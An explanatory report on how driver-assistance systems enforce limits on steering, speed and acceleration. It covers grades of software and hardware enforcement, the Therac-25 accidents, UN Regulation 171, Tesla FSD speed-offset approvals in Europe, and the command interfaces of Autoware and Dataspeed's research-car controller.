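# Software limits and hardware interlocks in driver-assistance systems

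## Software limits, hardware interlocks and the path from computer to wheels

A driver-assistance system steers a car and controls its speed, while the driver stays responsible and must keep watching the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, rates driving automation from 0 to 5 and places these systems at level 2. They typically combine adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car ahead, with lane centering, which steers continuously to keep the car in its lane. Designers set maximums for speed, steering torque and acceleration, and for how quickly each may change.

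The limits matter because the software can be wrong. If a camera misreads a lane marking or a calculation fails, the resulting command may be for far more steering than the road needs. The safeguard that stops such a command before it reaches the wheels is usually more software. It often runs on a separate controller from the one that issued the command, which is a real protection. A true hardware interlock, a physical or electrical device that blocks an action whatever the controlling software commands, is the exception. The clearest examples in cars protect the power electronics from damage and do not limit steering or speed.

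### One command, from start to finish

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes how a generic system responds when a car drifts slightly to the right on a motorway. Cameras find the lane markings. The driving software works out the path the car should follow, compares it with the car's position and heading, and converts the difference into a request for steering torque. Some designs cap that torque, for example at 3 newton-metres in either direction, so that the driver can overpower the system by hand, but the cap also limits how sharp a curve the system can manage.

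The request leaves the driving software through a control interface, a defined set of messages for requesting steering, braking or drive from another part of the car. In some systems, a command filter then blocks or trims commands outside set limits. For example, openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, keeps such limits in a separate safety model, as the company's page *Safety* describes.

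The next stage is the car's internal network. A modern car contains dozens of electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each run one function, such as power steering. Many of them exchange messages over a shared network called the CAN bus, and each connects to it through a transceiver chip. Infineon's *32-bit TriCore™ AURIX™ TC3xx microcontroller*, a chipmaker's introduction to functional safety, lists the protections a good transceiver should have: a time-out if the transmitting side sticks, a shutdown on overheating, and detection of short circuits. These protect the electrical connection but don't check the values in the messages, so a request for 30 newton-metres of torque would get through just as a request for 3 would.

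The steering ECU receives the request and applies a rule, called arbitration, to resolve conflicts between it, the driver's effort at the wheel and requests from other systems, such as stability control. The ECU then converts the resulting torque request into electric current. Its microcontroller sends switching signals, typically at 20 kilohertz, to a gate driver, a chip that turns six power transistors on and off. The transistors feed a three-phase motor, the actuator, which pushes on the steering column or rack. Drive commands in an electric car follow a similar route, ending in a traction inverter, the power electronics that feed the main motor.

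A limit can sit at several points along this route. Becker and colleagues allow for a torque cap either in the lane-centering system or in the steering system that carries out its requests. A limit catches only the faults that arise before it, so a cap in the driving software does not protect against a steering controller that misreads a sensible request.

### Four grades of enforcement

How useful a limit is also depends on how much it shares with the software it is supposed to restrain. Limits can be sorted into four grades by how much they share.

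A grade 1 limit is part of the program it restricts. In the generic system that Becker and colleagues analysed, one control module calculates both the torque to request and the maximum it may request. They identified seven ways the calculation of the maximum could malfunction, such as producing a limit that is too high, too low or stuck at one value, and all seven could lead to a hazard for the vehicle. A grade 1 limit works well against ordinary excessive requests, such as when a bend calls for more torque than the designers allow, but it is weak against a fault in the program itself, which may make the limit fail too.

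Grade 2 puts the limit in another program on the same computer. Infineon describes a common arrangement with three layers in one device. The first reads the sensors and commands the actuator, the second checks for critical failures and starts a protective action, and the third tests whether the second still works. The three-level monitoring in engine controllers builds on the same idea. Because the layers share a chip and its power supply, one fault can defeat several protections at once, which is called common-cause failure. Designers can reduce the overlap, for example by sending the two redundant signals from a motor's position sensor into the microcontroller through separate converters, as Infineon recommends.

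Grade 3 is an independent monitor, a check that runs on a separate processor or circuit. Infineon's example is the chip that supplies the microcontroller with power. The two chips exchange signal patterns during operation, and if the supply chip receives the wrong pattern several times, it can cut the microcontroller's power. It also has two output lines that force a traction inverter into a safe condition without the microcontroller. This is a strong protection against a computer that has crashed or malfunctioned, but not against a working computer that carries out a bad command, because that computer still returns the right patterns. Catching a bad command requires a monitor that checks the command itself, and that monitor will usually be software too.

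Grade 4 is the hardware interlock. A traction inverter has pairs of power switches, and if both switches in a pair conduct at once, they short-circuit the high-voltage battery. To prevent this, the microcontroller pauses briefly between switching one off and the other on. If that fails, two hardware protections still work whatever the microcontroller commands. Wiring between the two gate drivers keeps either switch from turning on while its partner conducts. If that wiring fails, a circuit in the gate driver detects the excessive current and turns the switch off.

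Interlocks of this kind protect transistors rather than limit steering angles, partly because transistor faults require a faster response. Infineon's guide allows a few microseconds to react to an overcurrent, but up to 60 milliseconds before unwanted torque at the driven wheels becomes dangerous, and it leaves the slower hazards to software. A circuit can also detect that two switches are both conducting without any other information, whereas the danger of applying 3 newton-metres of steering torque to the left depends on the road. A circuit could impose a fixed ceiling on the steering motor's current, but a ceiling high enough for parking would be far too high at motorway speed.

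Real designs mix grades of protection, and the grade of each protection depends on what controls it. It is easy to mistake a physical switch for an interlock when software operates the switch. In Infineon's example, the steering gate driver has an enable input that turns its output off, but the microcontroller operates that input, so software still controls the electrical cut. A second switch-off input works independently of the first, which allows something other than the microcontroller to control the cut.

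### The Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing physical interlocks is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The Therac-25's predecessors, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, were older machines to which the makers had added a computer for convenience. Their hardware could work without the computer and kept its standard interlocks. The Therac-20 also had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the outset and decided not to duplicate all of these mechanisms, so software took over many of the checks.

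One check concerned the position of a turntable that moved different equipment into the beam. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, because a filter in the beam's path absorbs so much of it. If the machine produces that current with the turntable in the wrong position, the beam reaches the patient at full strength. On the Therac-25, the computer both moved the turntable and checked its position.

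Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. In Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the wrong treatment mode and corrected it within the roughly eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets, but part of the software never registered the correction. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and the patient died five months later. A second patient at the same clinic died after the same error. In Yakima, Washington, the fault was in the software interlock itself. The program added one to a counter on every pass through its set-up routine and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press a button at that moment, when the program was skipping the check.

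The Therac-20 provides a nearly controlled comparison because it also had the Tyler bug. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the machine. Frank Borger, the physicist there, eventually traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment data. The bug killed patients in Texas, but it was only a nuisance in Chicago because the independent circuits kept the beam from turning on.

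After the second Yakima accident, the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. AECL added a circuit that halts the beam after a single excessive pulse, an independent sensor for the turntable's position, and a hardware interlock on the turntable. Leveson and Turner concluded that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They stressed equally that software was only one of several causes. AECL's first safety analysis had omitted programming errors, and the company was slow to pursue early reports of injury. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) found that software was still replacing hardware interlocks in aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants, and that it often controlled the interlocks that remained.

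The parallel with cars is limited, because a radiation machine can be made safe at any moment by turning off the beam, and a car travelling at 120 kilometres per hour has no equivalent switch.

### Safe states, and when switching off is safe

A system's safe state is the condition it enters when a fault occurs. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines it as an operating mode without unreasonable risk. That mode may be normal operation, reduced operation or off. For ordinary power steering, the safe state is off. The controller cuts the current so that the motor turns freely. The driver gets a warning and can still steer through the mechanical linkage, with more effort.

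How much care a function needs depends on what happens if it fails. ISO 26262 expresses this as an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Analysts score each hazard on severity of injury (up to 3), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, up to 4) and controllability (how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm, up to 3). The standard uses a table to convert these scores to a level, but when every score is at least 1, adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower requires only ordinary quality management.

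An ASIL measures rigour and does not determine which grade of enforcement a designer must use. Software can meet ASIL D. However, the standard gives designers a reason to separate the limit from the function, because it lets them divide a requirement between independent elements. One of the permitted splits that Infineon lists for ASIL D assigns the whole of D to one element and ordinary quality management to the other. A designer can then apply ASIL D to a small monitor instead of to the large, complicated program it checks.

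The hazard rating accounts for the driver through controllability. Becker and colleagues rated a sudden loss of lane centering at ASIL B if the system keeps the driver engaged, since that driver can take the wheel. They rated excessive steering at ASIL D even with an engaged driver. Their rating assumed no limit on torque, so it fairly indicates how much a limit reduces the risk.

If nobody is supervising, a system that switches off leaves the car with no one steering it, so the car needs a fail-operational design, one that keeps working after a first fault. Two controllers are enough for a system that may shut down, because a disagreement between them reveals a fault, but the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. With three controllers, the two that agree can outvote the faulty one and the system can carry on. Infineon describes another design for steering, with two complete channels.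 When one channel detects an error and goes silent, the other takes over.

Level 2 systems fall between these cases because their drivers are supposed to supervise but sometimes do not. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to respond with the steering wheel after a warning, and others that suggest attention takes around ten seconds to return to the road. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and 280 metres in ten. They therefore list immediate switch-off as a possible safe state only where the design keeps the driver engaged. Yet the level 2 systems they examined disengaged when they detected an inattentive driver, in one case within five seconds. For a driver who is not engaged, they rated the unexpected loss of lane centering at D, the same as for a car that needs no driver.

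## Speed caps and motion limits in the driving software

The driving software applies the first limits to a command. These grade 1 limits are numbers that the program uses to work out how fast to drive and how sharply to turn. For cars sold in Europe and several other markets, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets outer values for some of these limits in level 2 systems. A manufacturer must show a national approval authority that its system complies. The United States does not apply the regulation.

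### How the software arrives at a speed

The speed cap starts from two figures, the speed the driver sets and the legal limit for the lane. The software typically determines the legal limit from a camera that reads signs and from a stored map. Regulation 171 lets the cap come from either figure, but it must stay within the speed range for which the manufacturer designed the feature and must not exceed the highest legal speed in the country. Where that highest speed is 130 kilometres per hour, the system may not assist at 140, whatever the driver has set.

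Most of the detailed rules concern what happens when the speed limit changes. If a driver sets 45 on a road with a limit of 50 and the limit rises to 70, the cap stays at 45 because the driver's figure is below both limits. If the limit falls to 30 instead, the cap automatically falls to 30. The driver may also set 60 on the 50 road. The system must then show a visual signal once the car exceeds the limit, but it can keep assisting at 60 until it detects a new limit below 60. Manufacturers may add a step that lets the driver confirm or reject each change before it takes effect. They must also report each year the share of distance driven with the driver's own setting above the detected limit.

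The car often drives below the cap. Adaptive cruise control slows it behind other traffic, and the software also has to slow it for bends. In a bend, sideways acceleration equals the speed squared divided by the radius. If the software allows 3 metres per second squared (m/s²) and the bend has a radius of 150 metres, the highest speed is the square root of 450, about 21 metres per second (76 km/h), so a cap of 100 km/h has no effect there.

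Regulation 171 is stricter about keeping the car below the speed cap than about determining the road's legal limit. The system "shall" keep the car below the cap, which means it must comply in every test. It "shall aim to" determine the legal limit, which allows for occasional failure. If the camera misses a 30 sign and the map still shows 50, the car can therefore drive at 50 even though every part of the speed controller is working correctly.

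### Intelligent speed assistance

New cars in the European Union also carry intelligent speed assistance. The European Union (2021) adopted technical rules that allow the system to use cameras, map data and machine learning, and that give a real numerical sign precedence over any other information in the car. A later text from the European Union (2023) defines a warning function, which alerts the driver that the car is exceeding the limit, and a speed control function, which "attempts to limit" the car to that speed or below. Both use the "perceived" speed limit, which the rules define separately from the legal limit.

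Neither function stops a driver who wants to go faster. EU law requires that the driver be able to exceed the prompted speed and switch the system off, although it comes back on at the next start. The cap in a driver-assistance system restricts what the software may do while it is driving, whereas intelligent speed assistance prompts or resists a human driver. One good reason to let the driver overrule speed assistance is that a misread sign could otherwise slow the car in fast motorway traffic.

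### Limits on acceleration and jerk

Once the software has a target speed and a path, it limits how abruptly the car may follow them by capping acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Passengers feel high jerk as a lurch. High jerk also gives a driver who has to correct the car less time to act before the movement becomes large.

Regulation 171 gives several figures for cars and light vans, but not one for every direction of movement.

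| Movement | Limit | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration while keeping a lane | 3 m/s² | Higher values under four conditions |
| Sideways jerk | 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second | None stated |
| Sideways acceleration in a lane change | 1.5 m/s² beyond what the bend requires, 3.5 m/s² in total | None stated |
| Braking during a lane change | 2 m/s² | To avoid or soften an imminent collision |
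| Forward acceleration and other braking | No figure; must stay "manageable" for the driver and surrounding traffic | Harder braking where safety requires it |

A car may exceed 3 m/s² while keeping its lane, for instance to avoid holding up traffic in a bend, if it meets four conditions. The system must show the driver the situation that calls for the higher value, it must not be warning the driver about inattention at the time, and its behaviour must remain predictable and controllable. The car must also be travelling at or below the speed limit the system has detected, so a driver who has set a higher speed loses the extra allowance. Heavy vehicles have a lower limit of 2.5 m/s² and no such exception.

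Unlike a fixed ceiling on the steering motor's current, a limit on sideways acceleration restricts steering more as speed rises. A limit of 3 m/s² allows a curve with a radius as small as about 64 metres at 50 kilometres per hour, but only about 257 metres at 100.

The jerk limit then controls how quickly the steering may build up. Suppose a program recalculates its command 100 times a second, and a misread lane marking makes the raw request jump from zero to 4 m/s². The program first cuts the request to 3 m/s². A jerk limit of 5 m/s³ then lets the command rise by at most 0.05 m/s² per cycle, so it reaches 3 m/s² after 60 cycles, or 0.6 seconds. The car still responds to the error, but with a firm pull instead of a jolt.

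The jerk rule limits the average over half a second, so jerk can briefly exceed 5 m/s³. Sideways acceleration may change by up to 2.5 m/s² in that half second, and the whole change can occur within a fraction of that time if acceleration then holds steady.

### One metre in 1.1 seconds

Even within both limits, the software could wrongly steer a car on a straight road towards the next lane. Sideways acceleration would build at 5 m/s³ until it reached 3 m/s², then stay there.

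The sideways acceleration takes 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 seconds to build up to 3 m/s². By then the car's sideways speed is ½ × 5 × 0.6² = 0.9 metres per second, and it has moved ⅙ × 5 × 0.6³ = 0.18 metres, leaving 0.82 metres to reach 1 metre. With t as the time after the build-up, 0.9t + ½ × 3 × t² = 0.82, which gives t of about 0.5 seconds. The total is 1.1 seconds, when the car is moving sideways at about 2.4 metres per second. Because the limit on the build-up is averaged over half a second, the software could apply the first 2.5 m/s² almost at once, which would reduce the total to about 0.9 seconds. A real steering system could not respond quite that fast.

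A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side, so a sideways movement of one metre takes it over the marking. Its wheels reach the marking after about one second.

The most favourable comparison uses the 0.7 seconds that Becker and colleagues cite for distracted drivers responding to a warning with the steering wheel. In that time the car drifts 0.29 metres. If the driver then immediately produces an acceleration of 3 m/s² in the other direction, the drift stops after another 0.24 metres, and the car stays in its lane. But that response time is measured from a warning, and a system that has misread the road may not give one, in which case the driver has to notice the drift before responding.

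Regulation 171's lane-change rules allow more time, giving a driver approaching from behind up to 1.4 seconds before having to brake hard. If the supervising driver needed 1.4 seconds to counter the steering, the car would by then have moved almost 1.9 metres sideways, more than half a lane. The driver may also be looking away, since the system does not have to prompt them to look back at the road until they have looked away for five seconds.

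So a system can stay within both limits and still leave its lane before a normal driver reacts. The limits describe acceptable driving by a system that has read the road correctly. For mistakes, a separate clause in Regulation 171 requires the system's actions, including those that result from failures, to remain controllable given the driver's likely reaction time. Suggested methods include limiting the steering output and monitoring the driver, but the manufacturer can choose. A tighter limit on straight roads would help in this example, but if the software uses the same camera to judge whether the road is straight, the misreading that caused the steering could also lift the limit.

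### What the regulation requires of the hardware

Neither the main text of Regulation 171 nor the audit rules in its Annex 3 requires separate hardware to enforce a speed or motion limit. The regulation specifies how the system must behave and what evidence the manufacturer must supply. That evidence includes a list of everything the system controls and the range of each control, an explanation of how the design stays safe when something fails, and an analysis of individual faults.

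The audit rules mention a separate back-up system only as one possible response to a fault, alongside partial operation and removal of the function. They also allow several functions to run on one computer, which then needs only one hardware identification mark. To check the safety concept, the authority must simulate a failure in at least one unit, but the annex excludes multiple simultaneous failures from that check. The test could therefore miss a common-cause failure that disabled both a function and its limit, unless the manufacturer's own analysis had caught it.

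A grade 1 limit can meet these requirements if the manufacturer persuades the authority that failures remain controllable. Hazard analysis gives manufacturers a stronger reason than the requirements do to make the limit independent. For example, Becker and colleagues rated excessive steering ASIL D.

The figures above come from the original text, which UNECE has since amended. A United Nations (2025) notice made the first set of amendments, the 01 series, binding from 26 September 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, summarises the changes, which let systems start manoeuvres themselves and skip requests for the driver to put their hands on the wheel. It mentions no change to the limits on speed, acceleration or jerk, but the summary is short and could omit one.

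UNECE's members adopted a 02 series of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Countries have six months after formal notification to object, so the series cannot become binding before mid-December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) notes that the series covers speed limit assistance, so the rules for setting the cap may change. When China's delegate asked whether earlier versions had proved safe enough, the chair of the drafting group answered that each series adds new uses and does not correct safety deficiencies.

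In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council says that the new rules permit system-initiated manoeuvres on motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The Council objects that a camera can confirm where drivers are looking, but not whether they are paying attention. Even an attentive driver whose hands are off the wheel has to put them back before correcting the steering, while the sideways limits still allow the car to move one metre in 1.1 seconds.

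### Offsets in Europe and the United States

Regulation 171 lets a driver choose 60 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit, but the system "shall not enable the driver to set a default offset" above the detected limit. The 60 km/h setting ends when the car enters a 30 km/h zone. With a default offset of 10 km/h, the cap there would be 40 km/h, and the car would exceed every later limit without the driver deciding to do so again.

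In the US, Tesla's level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, long let drivers choose a percentage above the speed limit, according to the manual, as described in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. In 2025, version 14 removed the driver's maximum speed setting and introduced five speed profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max. Each profile determines the car's speed and how readily it overtakes and changes lanes. Tesla described Mad Max as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*.

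NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the Mad Max profile in October 2025, after drivers reported on social media that it could exceed posted speed limits. The agency added that the driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws (Claims Journal, 2025). Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a wider investigation of 2.9 million Teslas with FSD, following dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes. US manufacturers certify their own cars, so Tesla did not need approval to release the profile.

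The profiles were still in use in August 2026, when Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, indicated that the company had no plans to bring back the maximum speed setting and called it an "anti-pattern". Tesla wants the software to learn what the car's occupants prefer. *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes owners who object that they receive the speeding tickets and often have to take over because the speed is wrong. Their complaint has some force, since Regulation 171 requires a means for the driver to set a maximum speed, and a system with only profiles would not meet that requirement.

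In Europe, Tesla kept an offset that let drivers set FSD to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which permits 75 kilometres per hour on a road with a limit of 50. A car travelling at 75 has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy in a crash as the same car at 50. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 with provisional validity in the Netherlands. Electrek (2026) reported that the approval rested partly on Regulation 171 and partly on exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's approval law.

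Sweden's transport agency recommended against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the speed offset function. 周 (2026), in *自动驾驶可以超速*, relays the agency's argument that an automated system that systematically exceeds legal limits weakens the law and loses some of the safety that automation promised. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) objects on legal grounds. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* that FSD exceeded the limit in most of the 30 zones a Belgian road-safety group tested around Brussels. Either a misread sign or a permitted offset could produce that result.

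Germany's transport ministry accepted speeds up to 10% above the limit, reasoning that small excesses can smooth traffic, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. In November 2026, RDW approved cutting FSD's offset above the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The offset also resets to zero whenever the driver starts the car, and the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

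Whether this satisfies Regulation 171 depends on the meaning of "default". The reset prevents an offset from carrying over from one journey to the next. Within a journey, however, a driver who selects 10% still gets it at every new limit, which the clause seems meant to prevent. Tesla's approval also departs from the ordinary rules on speed. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, explains that the car may adapt to surrounding traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate.

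Ten EU countries had accepted the system by early November. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote. If the member states reject the system, the Dutch approval lapses after six months and the national approvals that depend on it end too.

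### Limits that an update can change

The maximum offset is a software parameter, so Tesla could change it from 50% to 10% with an over-the-air update, without altering any mechanical part. IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) reports that the update goes to cars with Tesla's HW4 computer. RDW found that the change would not impair how the system works or how the car drives, left the existing approval document unchanged, and informed the nine other countries that had accepted the approval.

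In early 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about 54,000 US cars (recall number 22V-037) to fix a safety defect in FSD. An earlier version of the software let cars roll through some all-way stop junctions at up to 5.6 miles per hour (about 9 kilometres per hour) when it detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians. Tesla disabled the function with an over-the-air update. This was legally a recall, although owners did not have to take their cars to a workshop.

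Software updates can improve safety because a manufacturer can fix a whole fleet in the time a workshop would need for a few cars. But an update can raise a limit as easily as lower it, and a mistake in an update also reaches the whole fleet. Limits can also change without an announcement. Tesla owners complained that the speed profiles behaved differently from one update to the next, with Standard too fast for some while Mad Max sometimes drove below the speed limit.

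Regulation 171 controls how manufacturers change the software. The manufacturer must be able to identify the software that affects the approval, comply with a separate UN regulation on software updates, and notify the authority of changes to the approved type. The authority can then record a minor revision, order more tests or require a new approval. Manufacturers must also guard against unauthorised modification. In the United States, a manufacturer can generally release a change without prior approval, and NHTSA can seek a recall if the change proves unsafe.

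An independent command limit elsewhere in the car would restrict the effect of a bad update, unless the update changed that limit too. For example, a torque cap in the steering controller would still hold if new driving software requested too much torque. Such a limit would not stop a raised speed offset, because 75 kilometres per hour is an ordinary speed for the motor and brakes, and detecting that it is too fast requires information about the road.

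## How control commands are exposed to software

After the driving software chooses a speed and a path, it sends requests to the controllers that carry them out. A request can specify a result, such as a speed, or an input, such as a torque at the steering column. The difference matters for safety because the receiving controller can check only what the request contains and what it can measure itself.

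### From a trajectory to a torque

Suppose the software has to take a car around a bend with a radius of 200 metres at 72 kilometres per hour (20 metres per second). It can command this turn in four main ways.

The most detailed request is a trajectory, a series of positions for the car over the next few seconds, with a time or speed for each. A controller that receives one can check whether the path stays in the lane and whether the car would enter a bend too fast.

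The software can instead request a speed and a curvature, which is one divided by the radius, or 0.005 per metre here. The controller then has no data on where the path leads, so it cannot distinguish a bend from a swerve into the next lane. It can still calculate the sideways acceleration by multiplying the curvature by the square of the speed, which gives 2 m/s² here, and reject any request above a limit.

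A third form of command specifies an acceleration and a steering angle. For this bend, a car with 2.8 metres between its axles has to turn its front wheels by about 0.8 degrees. The controller can work out the sideways acceleration only if it also knows the car's dimensions and current speed. The command also doesn't include a top speed, so a car accelerating at 1 m/s² gains 36 km/h every ten seconds until something else intervenes.

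The lowest-level commands are pedal positions, brake pressures and torques. The steering torque that turns the wheels by 0.8 degrees at 72 km/h has a different effect at walking pace, on ice or with the driver's hands on the wheel. A controller can cap the torque and how quickly it builds up, but it cannot predict from the torque alone how the car will move, so the driving software must set the right torque for the conditions.

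Higher-level command forms also rule out some mistakes by design. Autoware.Auto was a forerunner of the open-source driving software Autoware. Its *controller reference implementation* uses one acceleration value for both speeding up and braking, partly because a car should not normally do both at once. Its *vehicle interface prior art*, a survey of earlier designs, describes an interface that exposes brake and throttle separately. Software using that interface can apply both together unless something else prevents it.

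Real vehicles can take steering and speed commands in different forms. Autoware's *Control component design* describes a Lexus RX 450h that accepts a steering angle but needs pedal positions instead of an acceleration. Autoware's *Vehicle interface* explains that, for such vehicles, an adapter converts the requested acceleration using tables that give a pedal position for each speed and acceleration. If a table is wrong, the adapter can turn a request for modest acceleration into a hard press on the accelerator, and a limit on the requested acceleration will not prevent it.

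Anti-lock braking and stability control run in the brake controller, so they usually keep working whichever form of command the software uses. Autoware assumes a vehicle has both and relies on them when, for example, a tyre slips on one side and the vehicle starts to rotate. But they respond to a loss of grip or control, so they would not prevent a smooth turn into the next lane.

### Autoware's control command

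Research groups and companies adapt Autoware to their own vehicles. Its developers aim at automated driving beyond level 2, but they publish their interface in more detail than most carmakers do.

Autoware's */control/command/control_cmd* specification (2026) combines the second and third forms of request. Each command contains a target steering angle and steering rate for the front wheels, along with a target speed, acceleration and jerk. The last three should be consistent. If they are not, the vehicle's own software determines which takes priority, so a vehicle that follows the acceleration could exceed the target speed.

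Commands can come from the program that follows the planned trajectory, a human operator on board or at a remote station, or the emergency function that stops the vehicle. A command gate selects one source and trims abnormal values before passing the command on. The vehicle must also ignore commands in some control modes, such as manual driving.

Autoware normally sends a control command every 0.03 seconds. Its default settings assume a steering delay of 0.24 seconds, so the controller can issue eight commands during that delay.

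Autoware's specification requires the vehicle to make an emergency stop if commands arrive too rarely for its current speed. It sets no time limit, so whoever adapts Autoware to a vehicle has to choose one. Autoware's own monitor reacts too slowly to replace this check. It gives a warning below 5 commands a second and an error below 1, or after a full second without a command, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

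When a requested value exceeds the vehicle's physical limit, the vehicle reduces it to the maximum and must report the unacceptable value. The reduced command is physically possible but not necessarily safe. If the front wheels can turn by at most 35 degrees, a faulty request for 60 becomes 35, which would still be dangerous at motorway speed. A separate rate limiter may slow the change. Autoware.Auto's failure analysis also recommends limiting values this way, with a warning if a value is far out of range, since that could indicate a user's mistake or another fault.

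The two projects treat late messages differently. Autoware.Auto's analysis recommends ignoring any command with an older time stamp than the latest one received. Under the current specification, the last command to arrive takes effect regardless of its time stamp, so a delayed command could replace a newer one. At the normal rate, the next command would correct this about 0.03 seconds later.

Autoware specifies the emergency stop and the trimming of commands to physical limits, but the vehicle's side of the interface has to carry them out, so their independence depends on where the team adapting Autoware to the vehicle implements them. Autoware's *Vehicle interface design* does not define how accurately or quickly a vehicle must respond. It lists disengagement by turning the wheel or pressing the brake as an additional feature that depends on the hardware. The interface alone therefore does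 not guarantee that a person in the driver's seat can override the software.

### Dataspeed's controller for research cars

Dataspeed sells kits that let a computer operate the brakes, throttle, steering and gears of vehicles such as the Ford F-150 and Chrysler Pacifica. Its *Universal Lat/Lon Controller User’s Guide* (2022) describes a controller, built into the kit, so researchers don't have to control the pedals directly. Their software requests a speed of up to 45 metres per second (about 100 miles per hour) or an acceleration between −6 and 3 m/s². For steering, it requests a curvature or a yaw rate, which is how quickly the car rotates about its vertical axis.

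The controller runs on the kit's own steering and gear-shifting module, separately from the researchers' computer. It applies these limits:

| Limit | Lowest setting | Highest setting | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward acceleration | 0.3 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | Varies with speed |
| Braking | 0.3 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 12.75 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| Yaw acceleration | 0.5 rad/s² | 5.1 rad/s² | 1.0 rad/s² |
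| Jerk when using the throttle | 1.0 m/s³ | 25 m/s³ | 3.0 m/s³ |
| Jerk when braking | 1.0 m/s³ | 25 m/s³ | 5.0 m/s³ |

The jerk defaults are uncertain, because another part of the manual gives 1.0 for the throttle and 10.0 for the brakes.

The researchers' software can set every one of these limits while the car is moving. If it sends a value outside the range, the controller uses the nearest permitted value. Only the ends of each range are therefore independent of the driving software, and some are very loose. A sideways acceleration limit of 12.75 m/s² restricts almost nothing, because ordinary road tyres lose their grip well below that. Even the default of 4 m/s² is above the 3 m/s² that Regulation 171 normally allows for lane keeping.

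To apply the sideways limit, the controller calculates the largest permitted angle of the steering wheel:

largest angle = steering ratio × arctan(wheelbase × sideways limit ÷ speed²)

The steering ratio is how many degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels. With a ratio of 16, a wheelbase of 3 metres and the default limit, the steering wheel may turn about 157 degrees at 30 km/h but only 14 degrees at 100 km/h. If the software raises the limit to its maximum, the wheel may turn 45 degrees at 100 km/h. The formula uses the car's geometry and measured speed, not measured sideways acceleration, so a wrong speed reading would give a wrong limit.

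If the driving software stops sending its chosen limits, the controller returns to the defaults after one second, which can be less safe. For example, if a team had set the limit on sideways acceleration to 2 m/s² for a cautious test, the limit would double to 4 m/s².

If driving commands are interrupted for more than 100 milliseconds, the controller stops sending commands to the pedals and steering. The manual describes no automatic stop like the one Autoware requires, so the person in the driver's seat has to take over. This design is suitable only when a driver is supervising, as in a test car.

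The kit also accepts direct commands to the brakes, throttle and steering. When another program sends them, the controller stops controlling that function, and its limits no longer apply there. Dataspeed intends this for cases such as testing an emergency braking system, which has to brake hard while the controller is holding a steady speed. The controller resumes 70 milliseconds after the direct commands end. It also stops when it receives direct commands that the sender has marked as inactive, which could leave neither program controlling the speed. To avoid this, Dataspeed recommends that the sender stop sending direct commands when they are not in use, rather than marking them inactive.

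When the driver presses a pedal or turns the wheel, the controller turns off and stays off until software clears the override. The driving program can itself request that the override be cleared, so a careful team would make the program wait for the driver's agreement before requesting control again.

Any computer that already controls the kit's actuators can use the controller, and the manual does not describe any check of the sender's identity. Access depends on who can connect to the kit's network.

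### The messages that steering suppliers provide

A production car with lane centering already has an interface for steering requests. The power steering supplier defines the messages that the carmaker's driver-assistance computer uses to request steering, often as a torque. openpilot's add-on computer sends the same messages in place of the carmaker's system, after its own filter has checked them.

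Behind this interface, the steering controller enforces the supplier's cap on the torque it applies in response to assistance messages. The cap usually depends on the car's speed. It is independent of openpilot, since it runs on a different processor and the supplier wrote and tested it for the original system. That testing is less relevant if another program uses the messages in ways the original system never did.

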